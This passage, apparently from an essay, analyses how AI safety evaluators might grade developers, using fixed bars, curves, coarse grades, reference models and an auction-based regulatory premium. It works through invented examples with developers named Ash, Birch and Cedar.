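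Comparison also helps when nobody knows what level of performance is attainable. A regulator, for instance, may not know how cheaply a local water company could operate. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed setting each regulated firm's price according to the costs of identical firms, and showed that each would then make the efficient effort to cut costs. AI evaluators have the same difficulty, because nobody knows how low a useful model's rate of unsafe answers can go until a developer achieves it. Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, add that relative rewards adjust automatically when conditions change for everyone.

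These arguments are all about information. Holmstrom concluded in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that relative evaluation is useful only for extracting information, and that "competition per se is worthless". If an evaluator has another way to find out how hard a test is, it doesn't need rivals' scores for that purpose.

AI evaluators can estimate how much harder a test has become by keeping an old model unchanged and running it on every new test, an option the fruit farm's managers lacked. If the model scored 70 last year and scores 60 this year, the test is probably ten points harder, and no developer's current effort can affect that estimate. But if the new prompts exploit weaknesses that developers have since fixed, the old model's score will fall by more than newer models' scores, and the evaluator will overestimate the difficulty. The old model's scores also don't show how safe a new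 model could be.

### Fixed grades for developers that care about rank

A fixed scale can work better than a curve even if developers care mainly about their rank. In *Grading exams*, Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010) study students who care mostly about their standing in class and whose scores depend partly on luck. They prove that a fixed scale is better than a curve at getting students to work if their scores are independent, meaning that one student's luck is unrelated to another's. An unexpectedly hard test breaks this condition because it lowers everyone's score together. Their earlier paper, *Incentives in Games of Status*, states the result for students who know each other's abilities.

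Dubey and Geanakoplos also show that broad grades such as A, B and C often motivate these students more than exact scores. An invented example with two developers shows why. Customers prefer whichever has the better grade, an A starts at 85 and a B at 65, and every score within a range is equally likely:

| | Score with effort | Grade with effort | Score without effort | Grade without effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
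| Ash | 80 to 90 | A or B, equally likely | 70 to 80 | B |
| Birch | 60 to 70 | B or C, equally likely | 50 to 60 | C |

If the evaluator published exact scores, Ash would always be ahead, so neither developer would gain from effort. A curve that gave the better developer an A would have the same problem. With fixed, broad grades, the two can tie on a B. If both make an effort, Ash is ahead three times out of four and they tie the other time. Ash is ahead only half the time if it stops, and Birch never ties if it stops. Each therefore has a reason to keep working, as long as the effort isn't too burdensome.

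In this example, Ash gets an A only half the time even when it makes an effort. If an A started at 80, Ash could guarantee one by trying, and Birch would have no reason to try because it could never catch up. This fits Dubey and Geanakoplos's finding that when abilities differ widely, the best fixed scale awards fewer As than there are top-quality students.

Broad grades can have this effect only if customers can't see the exact scores. The Future of Life Institute publishes both grades and scores, so a customer can use the scores to rank OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which both have a C. Broad grades also give a developer little reason to improve if it is far from the next boundary. If the test turned out 30 points harder, both developers in the example would get a C whatever they did.

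Broad grades may also reduce withdrawal. In a model by Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *When is coarse grading better?* (2018), broad grades encourage candidates of middling quality to apply for certification. The public can then learn more overall because the extra participation outweighs the loss of detail.

In the earlier example, five developers scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and the publication cost was 15. With exact scores, the developer that scored 30 stayed silent, so buyers couldn't tell it from the one that scored 10. If the evaluator instead gives every score from 30 to 50 the same grade, buyers expect a developer with that grade to have scored 40. The developer that scored 30 now publishes, because buyers would otherwise assume it scored 10, and the gain of 30 exceeds the cost of 15. Buyers can no longer tell 50 from 30, but they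 can identify the developer that scored 10, which matters more if the least safe model does most of the harm.

### Six rules for the same three developers

Evaluators can also change how they set the bar. The following table applies six possible rules, and the ordinary average for comparison, to Ash, Birch and Cedar with their usual scores of 80, 72 and 58. Birch passes under all of them at first. The table shows its result and its bar after four different changes, with ties counting as passes:

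| Rule | Cedar improves to 79 | Cedar withdraws | All three score zero | Test is 10 points harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | fail (77) | fail (76) | pass (0) | pass (60) |
| Fixed bar | pass (70) | pass (70) | fail (70) | fail (70) |
| Frozen reference model | pass (70) | pass (70) | fail (70) | pass (60) |
| Highest average so far | fail (77) | fail (76) | fail (70) | fail (70) |
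| Average of the other developers | fail (79.5) | fail (80) | pass (0) | pass (59) |
| Fixed minimum plus a ranking | pass (70), third | pass (70), second | fail (70) | fail (70), second |
| Ordinary average, absentees fail and count as zero | fail (77) | pass (50.7) | pass (0) | pass (60) |

**A fixed bar** prevents a joint boycott, because if every developer scores zero, they all fail. No rival can make Birch give up by raising the bar beyond its reach. Cedar may still give up if reaching 70 takes more effort than a pass is worth, and any developer can still withdraw. The evaluator also has to choose the right level without knowing what is attainable, and a careful developer can fail an unusually hard test.

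**A frozen reference** gives the same protection against boycotts and moving bars. If the reference is an old model that the evaluator reruns on each test, it also corrects for the test's difficulty. But the evaluator eventually has to replace the model. *Yardstick competition* (2000), a study by the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), notes that a fast-changing industry such as telecommunications has to revise its yardstick constantly, and AI changes even faster.

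Developers may also hold back just before a replacement. Suppose an evaluator pays a fixed amount each year for every point above the bar, and every three years resets the bar to the three developers' average. A point that Birch gains only in the last year before a reset earns one payment, but it raises the next bar by a third of a point for three years, which costs Birch the same amount. If the bar stayed fixed for longer than three years, Birch would lose money on that point. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing a reference model that is already on the market before announcing the change.

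**A bar that can rise but not fall** also defeats a boycott, if developers have already set a reasonable record. But it makes every negative spillover permanent, which gives developers more reason to avoid setting a new record. Weak developers can also give up, because the bar never comes back within reach. In the table, Cedar's withdrawal raises the bar to 76 although nobody has become safer, and the bar would stay there even if Cedar returned. One year of unusually lucky scores would also raise the bar permanently.

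**An average that leaves out the developer being graded** is the version Shleifer used, according to CPB. It doesn't change the results of simple pass-or-fail grading, so the two rows of the table have the same passes and failures. A joint boycott still works, and Cedar's withdrawal still hurts Birch.

The difference appears when the evaluator rewards every point above the average. If the reward is r per point and the average includes all three developers' scores, an extra point earns Birch only 2r/3, as in the earlier example. If the evaluator leaves Birch's score out of the average it is compared with, the extra point earns the full r.

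In Garivaltis's exam, basing the curve on the other students' average would remove the points that students get back when they ease off. The following results are original calculations with his model. For the two students of ability 75%, full effort would be the only equilibrium, because the low-effort one would disappear. In the class of ten with three no-shows, everybody would turn up, though the weakest student would make only 2% effort. Average effort would rise from 18.5% to 24.2%.

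The drawback is that each student gets a different curve. The strongest student in that class would get about 65 free points and the weakest about 58, because the strongest student's classmates have a lower average. Students might reasonably object to a curve that gives more points to stronger students, who need them less.

Leaving a system out of its own reference would also improve AILuminate's incentives. In the earlier example, the reference was the small open model Fir's 1.2% rate of unsafe answers. Halving that rate wouldn't earn Fir a Very Good, because the reference would fall with it. To earn that grade, Fir would have to overtake Elm, whose 0.6% would then become the reference, and reach half of that, 0.3%. If MLCommons left Fir out of the reference when grading it, the reference would be Oak's 2.0%, and Fir would need to reach only 1.0%.

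**A fixed minimum plus a ranking** prevents a boycott and gives Cedar a goal that rivals can't move. The ranking also gives Ash and Birch a reason to go beyond the minimum, which a fixed minimum alone doesn't. But if customers buy only from the top developer, the original problem returns, because Birch can pass comfortably and still lose all their business when Cedar overtakes it. AILuminate's fixed threshold for an Excellent is a goal for the best systems rather than a minimum for the worst.

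**Publishing a failing result for absent developers** makes withdrawal less attractive to a developer that would have passed. Cedar would have failed anyway, so a pass-or-fail result gives it no reason to return, though a more detailed grade might. Counting Cedar's absence as a score of zero puts the bar at 50.7, which lets Birch pass with much less effort. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing the failure but using a bar that doesn't depend on Cedar's score. Customers may still mistake a developer's refusal to take part for evidence that its model is unsafe.

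The choice of rule can also affect whether developers share their safety work. CPB warns that firms in yardstick competition may invest less in things that also benefit others in their industry. Suppose Ash discovers a technique that would add six points to any developer's score. Its lead over the ordinary average grows by four points if it keeps the technique secret, but doesn't grow if it shares the technique with Birch and Cedar. With a fixed bar or a frozen reference, sharing wouldn't lower Ash's grade.

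An evaluator could combine several of these rules by using an old model as the minimum and listing developers that don't take part as failures. Birch would then pass in every column of the table except the one in which nobody makes an effort. But a developer already above the minimum would have no reason to improve unless customers or regulators rewarded improvement.

### Paying for the safer of two models

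Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose a reward for developers that go beyond the minimum. Their scheme works as follows:

1. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety and a deadline.
2. Each developer decides how much to spend on safety and submits its model.
3. The regulator bans any model that falls short of the minimum.
4. It pairs the remaining models at random and gives the developer of the safer one in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval of its model.

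The scheme is an auction in which the bid is the money a developer spends on safety, which it can't recover if it loses. Bornstein and colleagues prove that with a minimum alone, each developer either spends just enough to pass or doesn't submit a model. With the premium, a developer that takes part spends

b = p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z)dz,

where p is the cost of reaching the minimum, v is what the premium is worth to that developer, and F(v) is the share of competitors that value the premium less. F(v) is also the developer's chance of winning, because those that value the premium more spend more.

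To see what this means in practice, suppose that reaching the minimum costs $50 million. Developers' total values for deployment and the premium go up to $100 million, and the premium accounts for anything up to half. Putting invented values for Ash and Birch into Bornstein and colleagues' formulas gives these results:

| In $ millions | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Value of being allowed to deploy | 60 | 48 |
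| Value of the premium | 20 | 16 |
| Spending with a minimum alone | 50 | 0 (doesn't take part) |
| Spending with the premium | 55.5 | 53.5 |
| Chance of winning the premium | 55% | 44% |
| Expected profit with the premium | 15.5 | 1.5 |

The premium makes Ash spend more than the minimum requires and brings Birch back in. In Bornstein and colleagues' simulations, participation rises by up to 15% and spending by up to 20%, compared with a minimum alone. The amounts are approximate, because the formulas count every developer whose total value exceeds p as a competitor, even though some would do better to stay out.

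The comparison also overstates the contest's benefit. Developers earn no premium under the minimum alone, so some of the gain in participation may come simply from offering them more money. Suppose the regulator instead gave each developer half of its premium for passing. The cost would be about the same, since half of those that pass win the full premium in the auction. Birch would then earn $6 million instead of an expected $1.5 million, giving it a stronger reason to take part. Unlike a payment for passing, the contest encourages developers to spend beyond the minimum.

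The model also doesn't show that developers with weak safety skills would stay in. Bornstein and colleagues assume that a given level of safety costs every developer the same, so a "weak" developer is one that earns less from its AI model. If safety cost Cedar twice as much as it costs Ash, Cedar would have to spend $100 million to reach the minimum, and it would stay out if it valued deployment and the premium as much as Birch does.

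Lazear and Rosen found that contests between people of different ability are usually inefficient, with one type investing too much and the other too little. They suggest handicaps when abilities are known in advance. On a safety test, a handicap would encourage Cedar, but the premium could then go to the less safe of two models.

A developer has much more to lose by withdrawing from this scheme than from a voluntary index, because the regulator would ban any model it hadn't approved. The minimum also limits the damage from a boycott. If Ash and Birch were the only entrants, they could take turns winning by a tiny margin. Ash's average gain from the premium would rise from $5.5 million to nearly $10 million, and Birch's from $3.5 million to nearly $8 million, but neither could go below the minimum.

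Random pairing adds luck, since the two safest models may face each other while a less safe one wins an easier contest. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw many times or paying each developer according to its percentile, so that the median developer gets half the premium. Both methods reward safety more consistently, but a developer's payment still falls when a rival overtakes it.

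The scheme also depends on how well the regulator can measure safety. Bornstein and colleagues assume that higher spending always produces a higher score, and they leave to future work how to design a test that developers can't evade. Their main evidence for the link between spending and scores comes from an image classifier. As the share of training data from a minority group rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unfairness between groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This supports the assumption for one kind of fairness, but a language model developer might find it cheaper to train for the test and would still win the premium.

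A regulator could also reward extra safety without pairing developers. Lazear and Rosen show that when people don't mind risk, a prize for beating a fixed standard can motivate them as well as a prize for beating an opponent. The regulator could keep the minimum and pay a premium to every developer that reaches a second, higher mark. Birch would lose nothing if Ash succeeded, and Ash could share its safety techniques without losing the premium. But the regulator would have to know roughly how safe a model could be. It would pay nearly everyone for little improvement if it set the higher mark too low, and nobody would try to reach the mark if it were too high.
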